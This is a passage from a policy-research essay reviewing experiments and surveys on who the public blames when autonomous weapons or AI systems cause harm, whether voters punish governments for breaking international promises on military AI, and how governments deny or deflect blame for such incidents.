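They also call this consistent with a laboratory experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), *Hiding Behind Machines*, though the two studies disagree on the closest comparison. In that experiment, participants had five minutes to solve ten visual puzzles. Each then decided whether another player's pay should depend on the decider's own score or an agent's. The agent was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The experimenters had programmed the algorithm to perform as well as the people in the room. Afterwards, the affected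 players could raise or cut the pay of whoever had made the decision.

When things went badly, people who had delegated to an algorithm fared significantly better than people who had delegated to a human. The choice made no difference when things went well. However, a general who delegated to an AI got more blame than one who delegated to a person.

The human delegates may explain the difference. In the war story the human pilot deliberately commits an atrocity, so he attracts most of the blame. People are less likely to see an AI pilot as wicked, which leaves more blame for the general. In the laboratory the human delegate had only made mistakes with puzzles, so there was less reason to excuse the person who delegated. If so, Kneer and Christen's result may not carry over to an ordinary malfunction. When a drone mistakes an ambulance for a troop carrier, nobody has acted wickedly, and people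 might judge a commander more like those who delegated in the laboratory.

The laboratory study has the advantage that its participants punished each other with real money, whereas rating a fictional general costs nothing. But the harm in the study was a lost puzzle bonus, which is far less serious than civilian deaths. Feier and colleagues also found that participants did not anticipate the lighter punishment, as they were no more willing to delegate to the algorithm than to a person. Politicians might learn to anticipate it faster, since avoiding blame is a larger part of their job.

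### When a person shares control

Many governments promise that a person will supervise their weapons. The closest experiments on supervision concern cars. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies about crashes that killed pedestrians. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine.

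When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, and blamed the human (an average rating of 53) about as much as the machine (50). When both were at fault, because the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, participants blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in the first study (786 participants).

The gap arose mainly because the machine got less blame when a human was also involved. The average blame rating, which combines blame for the car and for its manufacturer, was 75.6 when the car that hit the pedestrian was fully autonomous. It was 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching and 48.5 when the human was driving and the machine was only the backup. A human supervisor who did nothing to prevent the crash therefore reduced the blame on the machine and its manufacturer by about a fifth.

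The effect is weaker than Elish's phrase suggests, because the human does not seem to take on much extra blame. It also disappeared in a third study, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. But it matches the reaction to a fatal Tesla crash in May 2016, when neither the driver nor the Autopilot software braked for a lorry's trailer. The press focused on the driver, partly because of a rumour that he had been watching a Harry Potter film. Awad and colleagues note that no evidence supported the rumour.

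When a decision-support system proposes a wrong target and an officer approves it, the case resembles the crash in which both drivers fail. That is roughly what happened in the Minab school strike, if the reported account is right. The car studies suggest that the officer's approval would take some blame off the software and its makers. Pacholska's argument about the villagers showed that asking a person to check can also give a state a legal defence. A promise of human control may therefore make a government look less guilty when that control turns out to have been superficial.

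The comparison with cars is limited, however, because the operator is the government's own soldier, whereas a driver is only the car company's customer. A government can blame the soldier, but voters who agree may go on to blame the people who trained and supervised him.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) studied humans and machines that act independently, with neither supervising the other. Its three studies had 628 participants and covered driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If this trade-off extends to governments, ministers would gain from anything that makes the machine look worse, even if their own conduct looks no better.

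### Makers, users and victims

A government can be the developer of an AI system, its user, or both. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found in three studies with 1,153 participants that people blame both developers and users heavily when an AI system's decision harms someone. Blame on developers depended largely on whether the decision seemed unfair, and blame on users more on how harmful it seemed. Blame on the AI depended little on either, and mainly on whether a participant thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Participants who thought it did make sense blamed the AI as much as they blamed the people.

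On these results, an army that writes its own targeting software could attract both kinds of blame, while one that buys the software would share the blame with the seller. Explaining what the software did might not reduce the army's blame much. Lima and colleagues found that simple explanations from the AI did not change how much people blamed anyone, unless the explanation revealed open discrimination, such as a decision based on race or gender. People then blamed the developers and users more.

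Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people assign fault when they would like to blame the AI but can't. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in civil cases. Each participant read two of four stories about harm involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice or a loss of data, and divided the fault among the victim, the AI's user, the company that deployed it and the AI itself. The researchers then told participants that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

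In the first round, 36% of the participants gave the AI some of the fault. In the second round, some of that fault went in many cases to the user or even the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that had put the AI into service. Nguyen and colleagues call this blame leakage, and they found it in 27% to 73% of the cases where a participant had blamed the AI, depending on how they calculated it.

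Voters are in a similar position to these jurors, because they can't punish software in an election. Some of the blame they would like to put on a weapon might go to its operator, or to civilians near a military target, rather than to the ministry that deployed it. But Nguyen and colleagues wrote their stories so that the victims and users plausibly shared the fault. In the kidnapping case, the victim's wife had posted the videos that made the voice cloning possible, and the victim paid without checking the story. The children in a bombed school have done nothing comparable, so less blame should shift to victims like them.

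The experiment also offers some support for Malle's model of blame. Three factors reliably predicted which of the people and companies got more of the fault: causing the harm, having a duty to prevent it, and being able to prevent it. By that reasoning, evidence that a minister received test results and ignored them should matter more than evidence about how the weapon's software worked.

### Opinions about the weapon before anything goes wrong

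Political scientists have more often asked whether people support autonomous weapons than whom they blame when one causes harm. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) surveyed 999 American adults in June 2022 about a hypothetical UN-mandated operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. In the scenario, a commander has to choose between a remotely piloted drone and one that selects its own targets. Participants read different information about how likely each drone was to mistake civilians for insurgents, then said which they preferred.

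When participants had no information about errors, only 7% preferred the autonomous drone. When they read that the two drones carried an equal risk, the odds of preferring the autonomous one doubled. When the remotely controlled drone was modestly riskier, the odds rose another tenfold. Taken at face value, these ratios imply that support rose from 7% to about 13% and then to about 60%. An even larger safety advantage made no significant difference.

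Much of the initial dislike probably came from an assumption that autonomous drones make more mistakes. A separate group of 300 Americans, who were given no figures, estimated the risk of hitting the wrong target at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the other drone.

Another group in the main experiment read that both drones were equally risky and that military officers would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This did not significantly increase support for the autonomous drone. In a further survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths from an autonomous drone, and 55% thought it would be harder to hold someone morally responsible. People who held these views were no less likely to support using one.

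Most Americans recognise the responsibility gap, but it doesn't seem to affect which weapon they prefer. That is mildly discouraging for political enforcement, because a government that wants to buy autonomous weapons may face little public pressure to show who would answer for their mistakes. The mistakes themselves seem to matter much more to the public. A government with credible data showing that its drones kill fewer civilians than human pilots do would probably have public support for buying them. The survey did not test whether the same data would reduce the blame after a massacre.

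In 2026 the same researchers and Anja Dahlmann published *Mind over Metal*, an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. They registered their plan before collecting data, and they varied what respondents were told about targeting risks and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, information about risk had similar effects in all four countries, and the type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons overall. Sensitivity to error is therefore not limited to Americans, but the experiment measured support for the weapons, not blame for what they do.

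### From a general to a government

The general in Kneer and Christen's story is the closest equivalent in these experiments to a political leader, but the resemblance is limited. He personally sent one aircraft on one mission, whereas a defence minister may have approved the purchase of a thousand drones five years earlier, on the advice of officials who had seen the tests. That distance should reduce the blame. But voters know who the minister is, and the opposition has a strong incentive to remind them who signed the contract. Many voters will also judge the minister partly by party loyalty, a factor missing from the story about General Smith.

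None of the experiments includes a prior promise by the government, and the content of such a promise could matter a great deal. Suppose a government has promised that its attacks will respect humanitarian law, and an autonomous drone then bombs surrendering soldiers. The government can say it neither wanted nor expected this, and people who judge by intention and control may accept the excuse.

Now suppose it has promised that a person will approve every strike, and it deploys a drone that needs no approval. It has broken its word before the drone hits anything, through a decision that officials made deliberately. Sparrow's argument does not excuse them, since they had full control over the decision, even if they had none over the drone. People who judge by intention should then be *more* severe than they would be about a pilot's mistake. (A drone that is supposed to wait for approval but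 attacks without it because of a fault is closer to the first case.)

An experiment on whom the public blames would not be hard to run. Participants could read about the same deadly strike by a drone that was remotely controlled, supervised or fully autonomous, with or without an earlier promise of human control. They would then rate separately how much they blame the operator, the commander, the manufacturer, the defence minister, the head of government and the machine.

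It would need more people than the studies of generals and cars might suggest. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* between two groups, each group needs about

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

participants. The effect on General Smith, with a *d* of 0.65, needs only 37 or so. If the effect on a head of government were a third as large, each group would need roughly 335, and the six versions together about 2,000. To test whether a promise changes the effect of autonomy, each group would have to be about twice as large again, because that means comparing four averages instead of two. A national survey can manage such numbers, but a study with fifty people per version could easily miss a real effect on the government and lead its readers to conclude that autonomy makes no difference.

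## Whether voters punish governments that break international promises

Political scientists have studied for three decades what happens to leaders who break international promises, but almost always in cases where the leader chose to break them. Their research is still the best guide to whether voters care about broken promises. If voters forgive a president who deliberately breaks a promise, they will probably also forgive him when an autonomous drone breaks one.

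### How a public promise ties a leader's hands

The idea of audience costs goes back to James Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994). Fearon modelled a crisis as a "war of attrition" between leaders who can attack, back down or escalate at any moment. A leader who backs down loses support at home, and loses more the longer the public confrontation has lasted. A leader who would rather give way than fight therefore has good reason to do so early, and one who keeps escalating is probably willing to fight.

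The same logic should apply to a promise of restraint. Suppose a government promises that a person will approve every strike. It would lose support over the promise only if it broke it, so a government that plans to cheat has more reason not to make the promise.

Snyder and Borghard (2011), who criticise audience cost theory in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, summarise two reasons its supporters give for why voters might punish a broken promise: voters may think the leader has damaged the country's credibility, or they may conclude that he is bad at foreign policy. The second reason applies better when an autonomous system breaks the promise. A minister whose drone ignores its operator hasn't lied to anyone, but he may look incompetent for having promised something he couldn't deliver.

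### Inconsistency, belligerence and the policy itself

Audience costs are hard to observe in real crises, because a leader who expects voters to punish a bluff severely won't bluff. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem by running experiments within opinion surveys. In the standard design, one group reads about a president who stays out of a foreign conflict, and another about a president who threatens to intervene and then stays out. Both presidents stay out, so any difference in approval should come from the empty threat. Tomz found such a difference under a wide range of conditions, and it grew with the level of escalation.

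Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that voters may be punishing two separate things here. They may dislike the inconsistency, or they may dislike that the president threatened force at all, which Kertzer and Brutger call a belligerence cost. A third group, who read that the president made the threat and then went to war, helps to show the difference. Let *S* be approval of the president who stayed out from the start, *T* approval of the one who threatened and backed down, and *F* approval of the one who threatened and fought. Then

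*S* − *T* = (*S* − *F*) + (*F* − *T*).

Suppose approval is 60% for a president who makes no threat and stays out of a war (*S*), 50% for one who threatens force and follows through (*F*), and 45% for one who threatens force and backs down (*T*). These figures are invented. The president who backs down is 15 points below the one who stays out, but at most five of those points can be a penalty for inconsistency, because the president who kept his word is already ten points down. Some of the five may come from people who just wanted the war.

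The last difference, *F* − *T*, is also the one that matters to a president who has already made the threat, because saying nothing is no longer an option. Trager's *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* points out that Tomz had not compared audience costs with the cost of going to war, so it reports two large survey experiments that measured presidential approval at every possible outcome of a crisis, including war. A government that has promised human control faces a similar choice. If keeping the promise means losing a battle because an enemy has jammed the radio links its operators need, voters might punish that too, so the promise binds only if breaking it would lose the government more support than keeping it.

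*What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?* (2019) questions whether the experiments support the theory that voters punish empty threats out of concern for the nation's reputation. It argues that the scenarios in earlier surveys mixed different factors together.

A promise of restraint isn't belligerent, so the part of the political cost that comes from belligerence should disappear. Voters who thought the promise naive from the start might instead be relieved when the government breaks it.

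### From threats to trade, refugees and the climate

Researchers have since applied the theory beyond military crises. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the experimental evidence up to then as "somewhat mixed". They cite, among others, a trade experiment by Stephen Chaudoin. In an early version of that work, *Promises or Policies?* (2012), he asked whether an audience cares more about a leader's consistency or about the policy itself. In *Do Pledges Bind?*, Casler, Clark and Zucker (2024) count trade and the treatment of refugees among the areas where leaders lose support for inconsistency, even though they often inherited the agreements from a predecessor. On refugees, governments are bound by a UN convention.

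Casler and colleagues study the Paris Agreement on climate change, which is closer to the AI commitments than a military threat is. Each state sets its own target for cutting emissions, and no court or inspector can penalise it for missing the target. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz had already found that Americans disapprove when a country fails to meet such a commitment, but in their work somebody publicly denounced the government, for example by saying that the country should be ashamed. Casler and colleagues wanted to know whether voters would react to the failure alone, and whether they would vote differently because of it.

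They ran three experiments on Americans:

- In the first, participants chose between invented candidates whose backgrounds and policies varied at random. A candidate's position on an American climate commitment was among the strongest predictors of the choice, both in general elections and in Democratic primaries.
- The second varied whether a president's policies were compatible with the American pledge and whether similar countries were on course to meet theirs. Participants disapproved of failure, particularly when the other countries were succeeding, and thought it damaged America's reputation. This held for Democrats, Republicans and independents.
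- The third described the president's policies as generally pro-climate, and told only some participants that these policies would probably help the country to meet its goals. Those participants approved of the president more.

The third experiment was designed to separate the effect of the promise from the effect of the policy, but it does so only partly. A president whose policies are likely to meet a target probably has stronger policies than one described only as "pro-climate", so participants may have been rewarding results. No participants read about a broken promise either, since the comparison group was told nothing about the target.

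The second experiment is more encouraging for enforcement, but it found that voters were harsher when other countries kept their word, which is a problem for AI commitments. Neither Russia nor China has endorsed the Political Declaration on military AI, and outsiders can't easily tell which endorsing states comply. An American government accused of a breach could say that its main rivals never made the promise, and voters would have little evidence that other countries were complying any better.

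Climate pledges also include numerical targets. In 2021 the United States pledged to cut net emissions to 50–52% below their 2005 level by 2030, and independent monitors estimate each country's progress. Casler and colleagues examined about 95,000 American television news segments from 2009 to 2020 and found that mentions of the Paris Agreement were correlated with more talk of countries being on or off track, though climate coverage may have been changing for other reasons. Casler and colleagues expect the effect on voters to weaken when a pledge is vague. Most AI commitments have no numerical target, and nobody publishes an annual estimate of how many strikes a person approved.

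### Would the disapproval reach the ballot box?

Survey respondents can withdraw approval without giving anything up, but a voter who wants to punish a president for one broken promise may have to accept a candidate with worse policies on everything else. The candidate experiment is closer to this choice, and Republicans behaved differently in it. Some of them supported keeping to climate agreements in principle, but this didn't change which candidate they picked once they also saw the candidates' other positions. A Republican president could therefore miss the target and disappoint some Republicans without losing their votes.

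In 2017 Donald Trump went further than missing a target and announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. In a survey afterwards, 55% of Americans said this hurt their country's leadership in the world. Trump lost the 2020 election and won the one in 2024. Neither result is strong evidence of how voters judged the withdrawal, because they were also judging the pandemic, inflation and the candidates themselves. But the withdrawal was public and did not end his career.

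Snyder and Borghard looked for audience costs in real crises after 1945, including Suez, the Cuban missile crisis and the seizure of American hostages in Iran. They found hardly any. Where audience costs appeared, they were secondary, and the public had wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat.

Supporters of the theory can reply that if leaders avoid the bluffs that would hurt them most, the remaining cases will show only small audience costs. On this view, audience costs may have their greatest effect by deterring bluffs, which leaves no case to study. Snyder and Borghard agree that leaders avoid reckless bluffs, but they think the main reason is that empty threats are bad policy. Both explanations predict few bluffs, so it's difficult to tell which is right by looking only at what leaders did. Snyder and Borghard's cases are better evidence against large and frequent audience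 costs than against any audience costs at all.

Researchers are also studying threats of force, which carry a risk of war. A pledge to keep humans in control of weapons carries no such risk when a government makes it, so governments may make such pledges more freely and break them more often. More broken pledges would make any punishment by voters easier to observe.

### Promises with a way out

Snyder and Borghard report that, historically, leaders have usually left themselves room to retreat. The Eisenhower administration, for example, said it would respond to aggression "at places and with means of our own choosing". When a promise is vague, the public can't easily catch a leader breaking it. The leader can claim that the event wasn't the kind he meant, or that he will act later or by other means.

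An online experiment with 1,001 Americans tested this with a fictional scenario in which North Korea attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons. Some participants read that the US president had threatened beforehand to respond to such an attack with nuclear weapons. Others read that he had made a vaguer threat that left all military options open, and a third group read of no threat. When the president then responded with conventional weapons, his approval was significantly lower after the explicit threat than after the vague one. The vague threat did not detectably lower his approval compared with making no threat.

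Participants seem to have understood what the vague threat implied. In a follow-up with 151 people, those who read it thought a nuclear response was about as likely as did those who read the explicit threat, although a sample that small could miss a modest difference. They apparently didn't see the vague threat as a commitment.

A government that promises only "appropriate human judgement" over its weapons is like the vague president, whereas one that promises that a person will confirm each target has made an explicit commitment. Governments presumably prefer the first wording partly for this reason. Cautious governments are therefore least likely to make the commitments that would best create audience costs.

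In the same experiment, approval also depended on the policy itself. After the vague threat, participants approved less of a president who used nuclear weapons than of one who did not. Snyder and Borghard believe this is normal, and that the public cares more about a policy's consequences than about whether it matches what the leader said. They found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

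How voters react to a broken AI commitment depends partly on whether they wanted the limit in the first place. Citizens who never wanted it will forgive a government that ignores it, while those who wanted it badly would be angry even if the government had promised nothing. Their anger therefore isn't strictly an audience cost, which is a penalty for breaking the promise itself. This distinction matters little to a politician who is losing votes, but it matters for judging whether a declaration adds anything. If voters react only to the policy, persuading them that autonomous weapons are dangerous will do more than getting a minister to sign another statement.

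### Leaders with no election to lose

Fearon expected democracies to gain most from audience costs, since their leaders answer to a wide public. An autocrat may still answer to generals and party officials who can remove him. They might be better informed than voters, because some would know what mode a drone was in. But they would also want to keep the capability secret, and they have little reason to punish a leader for a breach they helped to carry out.

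People can't punish their government for breaking a promise if they never learn that it did. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press, because without one people have no reliable way to find out whether their leader's foreign policy has succeeded or failed. China and Russia lack a free press, which removes most of the domestic pressure the theory relies on.

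An AI agreement between Washington and Beijing would therefore be lopsided, because an American president who broke it might lose votes, while a Chinese leader could probably keep a breach out of the news. The advantage to Beijing may be smaller than it looks, though. Snyder and Borghard found that authoritarian governments don't perceive audience costs in the way the theory assumes, so a Chinese leader might not believe that the risk of losing votes constrained an American president, even if it did.

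### What people want from AI rules

Voters have no reason to defend a rule they don't want. The strongest American evidence that they want rules on autonomous weapons is a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The program asked 1,202 adults whether the United States should work towards a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Overall, 74% said yes, including 75% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats. Because the overall figure is lower than either party's, support must have been lower among people who identify with neither.

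The figure fell from 81% in March 2024 to 74% in 2025, which is still a very large majority. The 2025 survey had a margin of error of three points. If the earlier survey's margin was similar, the margin on the change is about √(3² + 3²) ≈ 4.2 points, so the seven-point fall is probably real.

Before answering, participants read a briefing and the best arguments from both sides, which experts from each side had reviewed. Majorities of 60–64% found the arguments *against* a treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies who use such weapons could gain the upper hand. The arguments in favour did better, at 74–81%. So the 74% describes people who have just heard a balanced debate, and few voters ever do. Many of them could also see the sense in the other side's case, which a government accused of a breach would certainly put to them. (The sample came from online panels, and the response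 rate was 7.9%.)

Other surveys suggest weaker opposition to the weapons. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. The least popular use in every country was a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention. But its average rating fell below the midpoint only in Britain, at 3.89, so Americans were, on average, not against it. (The paper also gives the midpoint as 3.5, but the middle of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4.)

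This can be reconciled with the 74%. The system in the nine-country survey defends against enemy units, and its description doesn't mention civilians or loss of control, which featured in the Maryland arguments. A person could also find a weapon appropriate for her own army while rivals have it, but prefer that nobody had it. That combination is bad for enforcement, because she would support a treaty in a survey, but if the treaty existed and she suspected China of cheating, she might well want her own government to cheat too.

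Some patterns in Jungherr and colleagues' data fit this reading. More hawkish people were more supportive of military AI. Contrary to the researchers' expectation, people who saw AI in general as riskier were also more supportive, though only by about 0.1 points for each extra point of perceived risk. The researchers suggest that some respondents who fear AI may think their country can't do without it, but their data can't confirm this. Moral objection to machines making life-and-death decisions was unrelated to support for military AI overall, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous system. A government that broke a promise about decision-support software would therefore probably meet less moral resistance than one that removed people from lethal attacks altogether.

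Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked about regulation more broadly. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented proposals and asked which they preferred. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. The preference for safety was by far the strongest. People chose safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first ones 44%, a gap of 12 points. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as large, though it was stronger for warfare than for policing or the workplace.

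China and the United States, the two countries that matter most for frontier AI, were the exceptions. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. An opposition party in Washington that wanted to exploit a breach would therefore probably gain more by accusing the government of putting people in danger than by accusing it of breaking its word to other countries.

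Political ideology had no significant effect on support for regulation in this study, and the Maryland survey found the same lack of division on autonomous weapons. This removes one of the usual obstacles to voters punishing a president who breaks a promise, because his own supporters want the rule as much as everyone else. That agreement may not last once a president is accused of a specific breach, since his supporters then have a reason to change their minds about how much the rule matters.

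### From hearing about a breach to changing a vote

Voters have to learn of a breach from someone, and few of the people who could tell them are neutral. *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs* (Slantchev 2006) models two ways for citizens to learn whether a policy is good: from the government and the opposition, both of which may distort the facts for political reasons, or from the media, whose reports are noisy and perhaps biased. Both sources are weaker than usual for autonomous weapons, because the opposition may not have seen the classified logs and journalists have already reported one drone attack that never happened.

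A rough calculation suggests how much might be left. Suppose half the electorate supports the government and, as in the Maryland survey, 74% of those supporters want the rule. If 40% of them hear about the breach and believe it, and 5% of that group care enough to switch to the opposition, the government loses

0.5 × 0.74 × 0.4 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0074,

or about 0.7% of all voters. Each of them takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin between the parties moves by about 1.5 points. That would decide a close election and make no difference in most others. Only the 74% comes from data. The 5% is the number that matters most and the one with the least evidence behind it, since no survey described here asked anyone to vote on an AI promise that a government had broken.

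The American midterm elections of November 2026 were a poor test of whether voters punish broken international promises. The United States had changed its votes at the UN, but this broke no promise. Even a clear swing among voters worried about AI would have reflected their views on jobs, data centres and AI companies as well as on weapons. To detect an audience cost, researchers would need to compare voters who knew about a particular promise and its breach with otherwise similar voters who did not.

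A fatal strike might raise all the hypothetical figures at once. A strike that killed children at a school would get far more attention than a missed emissions target, and it would also shift blame up or down the chain of command in the ways that experiments on machine-caused harm describe. But the public would be reacting mainly to the deaths rather than to the broken promise. A breach that killed nobody, such as quietly removing the approval step from a drone's software, would be a much better test of whether voters punish the broken promise itself, but it would probably go unnoticed.

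### Using AI promises to tie a state's own hands

Some researchers nevertheless want governments to use audience costs deliberately. CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), from a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. A costly signal is a statement or action for which the sender pays a price if it doesn't follow through. The centre describes four kinds:

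| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | CSET's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but can recover some of it | Investment in more interpretable models |

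CSET also lists votes in multilateral bodies as a way for governments to tie their own hands. Washington's reversals at the UN suggest that such votes constrain them only weakly, and hardly any American voters can have noticed the reversals. A commitment to test models before release is more likely to work, since the public can at least ask to see the results.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider a much harder case. If other governments came to believe that the United States would soon have AI powerful enough to overwhelm them, even if they had nuclear weapons, they might attack first to prevent it. The United States could try to avert an attack by promising never to use such AI to threaten another country's survival. Patell and Guest ask whether anyone could believe that promise. They do not claim that this strategy is the best one, or even that such an advantage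 is technically possible.

Patell and Guest are mostly pessimistic about audience costs. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country seemed to gain from it. Snyder and Borghard's historical work supports this doubt, although Patell and Guest also cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei, who concludes that audience costs can make assurances credible. Foreign governments might not be able to impose the costs that voters don't, because a state with overwhelming power would have little to fear from them.

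In this case *G*, the gain from breaking the promise, might be world domination, which would outweigh any fall in a president's approval rating.

Spending money on reassurance doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a state gains *B* by avoiding a preventive attack, and a gesture that would persuade its rivals costs *s*. A state that really intends to show restraint will pay if *s* is less than *B*. An aggressive state also gains the chance to dominate the others later, worth *G*, so it will pay anything up to *B* + *G*. The aggressive state will therefore pay any price the restrained state would. A price between *B* and *B* + *G* is even worse, because only the aggressive state would pay it.

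Patell and Guest see more promise in reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke a commitment. These would work whether or not voters cared, but the assets would have to be worth more than the United States would gain by breaking the commitment, and such an arrangement has almost no precedent.

Their case for restraint is more persuasive when they drop the assumption that everyone is certain. An adversary might doubt that decisive AI is possible, that the United States will get it first, or that the United States would use it to destroy anyone. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the adversary puts each of these at 50%, given the ones before, and would attack if the combined risk were over 10%. The combined risk is 12.5%, so it attacks. A promise, backed by diplomacy and some visible limits on the AI systems themselves, could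 prevent the attack by lowering the last probability from 50% to 40%. Ordinary audience costs might contribute to a reduction of that size.

Binding leaders to their promises can also make matters worse. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) estimated audience costs for 125 countries from data on their disputes. It found that higher audience costs encourage a country to start disputes, because the other side expects it to stand firm and is more likely to back down. Leaders can also bind themselves to an AI race, just as they can to limits on AI. A president who has promised voters that America will beat China to the most powerful AI would break that promise by agreeing to slow down.

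Promises also have to outlast the people who make them. Patell and Guest point out that a state's intentions can change when new officials arrive or when power changes the existing ones. Casler and colleagues think that voters hold leaders to their predecessors' pledges, but Trump's two terms suggest that a president can treat a predecessor's agreement as a mistake to correct. Joe Biden made his agreement with Xi Jinping on nuclear weapons only two months before leaving office. If Trump abandoned it, his opponents could accuse him of breaking a promise the United States had made, but not one he had made himself.

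## How governments deny, excuse and shift the blame

An accused government can usually respond before anyone punishes it. Reporters ask it for comment, and it often knows more about the incident than they do. If it persuades enough people that the incident didn't happen, or that nobody could have prevented it, the government may escape punishment.

Morse and Pratt (2025), in *Smoke and Mirrors*, sort governments' responses to accusations into three kinds: denying the facts, disputing the rule, and arguing that the circumstances justify an exception. For autonomous systems, three others are worth listing separately: calling the harm an accident, blaming the machine or its maker, and saying the government can't comment until an inquiry has finished. A government can use several of these at once, even if they contradict each other.

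### Six ways to answer an accusation

A government can deny a breach by disputing the evidence, or the connection between the evidence and the state. Russia called the massacre of civilians in Bucha a fabrication. Iran at first blamed the crash of an airliner in January 2020 on a mechanical fault, then admitted to "human error" in a crisis that it said the United States had caused. Autonomy makes a breach easier to deny because the government has so little to dispute. If it promised that a person would approve every strike, it can admit the strike, the weapon and the deaths, and claim only that somebody approved the target. Its army holds the log that could disprove this. Turkish officials responded to the accusation about the Kargu-2 in roughly this way.

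A government can also admit what it did but dispute the rule, or attack the institution that applies it. In the 1980s the United States dismissed the International Court of Justice, which had ruled against it over Nicaragua, as a "semi-legal, semi-juridical, semi-political body". This defence aims to make people doubt that there was a breach, or that it matters. A government with autonomous weapons could say that rules written for soldiers don't suit machines, but that would be awkward for the fifty or so states that have pledged to use military AI in line with humanitarian law. It could more easily dispute what "human control" means, since few commitments define the term.

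A government that pleads circumstances accepts the rule but asks for an exception, as Russia did when it called its invasion of Ukraine self-defence. It hopes to reduce blame, since people can be certain that a state did something and still think it had no better choice. Autonomy makes this plea much more believable. A commander can say that the enemy had jammed the radio links, or that missiles were arriving too fast for anyone to approve each interception. Both happen in war, and outsiders can rarely check a particular claim. A politician who makes this plea needs only to win some sympathy, not to meet the strict legal conditions for force majeure.

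Governments also deflect blame by calling the harm an accident, which implies that no one intended it. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) collects American examples. The US government called the destruction of an Iranian passenger plane in 1988, which killed 290 civilians, a "tragic and regrettable accident". It called the 2015 attack on the Kunduz hospital a "tragic incident" and a 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul a "tragic mistake". Crootof, a law professor, argues that there is a gap in the law for accidents, and that the same excuse also works with the public. Most people have seen software fail, so they can easily believe that harm by an autonomous weapon was an accident, at least the first time.

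Blaming the machine or its maker goes further, because it offers the public a culprit. This defence depends on autonomy, since a rifle can't choose its target. But if a government promised human control, saying that the machine chose the target comes close to admitting that it broke the promise. The maker can also dispute the blame, and voters may blame whoever chose the machine, as participants did with General Smith.

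A government that delays its findings withholds evidence, possibly until after an election in which voters might have punished it. Until it publishes, it can also change its defence, for example from denying the breach to calling it an accident, without contradicting its own report. A long inquiry is more believable for an autonomous system than for a soldier who shot someone at a checkpoint, because working out from secret records what complicated software did may really take months.

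A government's defences can work together even if each one persuades few people. In the earlier formula, denial and delay lower the chance that evidence emerges or that someone ties the conduct to the state, and excuses lower the chance that people blame the government and act on it. If the government's messages reduce all three probabilities from 0.7 to 0.6, the punishment needed to deter a breach rises from about 2.9 to 4.6 times the gain from it.

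### Testing the defences on the public and on diplomats

Morse and Pratt surveyed about 2,800 Americans in September 2024 to test three defences: denial, disputing the rule and pleading circumstances. Participants each read two scenarios set five years in the future. In one, an unnamed country's troops may have invaded a neighbour, with hundreds of casualties. In the other, a government was accused of imprisoning its opponents, and dozens had died. The researchers randomly varied whether the country was a democracy and whether it had a record of obeying international law.

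Participants then read the government's response. In the invasion scenario, it either:

- declined to comment,
- denied involvement and said that separatists had carried out the attack,
- admitted the attack but called the traditional limits on force obsolete, or
- admitted the attack but said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists.

Some participants who read a defence also read a reply from a UN expert body. The reply cited physical evidence and witnesses against the denial, defended the importance of the law, or rejected terrorism as a justification. Everyone then rated their support for four punishments: a public demand to stop, expulsion from the UN Human Rights Council, economic penalties and material help for the victims. Morse and Pratt combined the answers into one index. The table compares each defence with declining to comment, across both scenarios.

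| Defence | Certainty that the government did it | Outrage | Willingness to punish | Effect of the UN's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | Fell by about 0.3 on a 5-point scale | No significant change | Fell by 0.16 | Cancelled the defence |
| Disputing the rule | Rose | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
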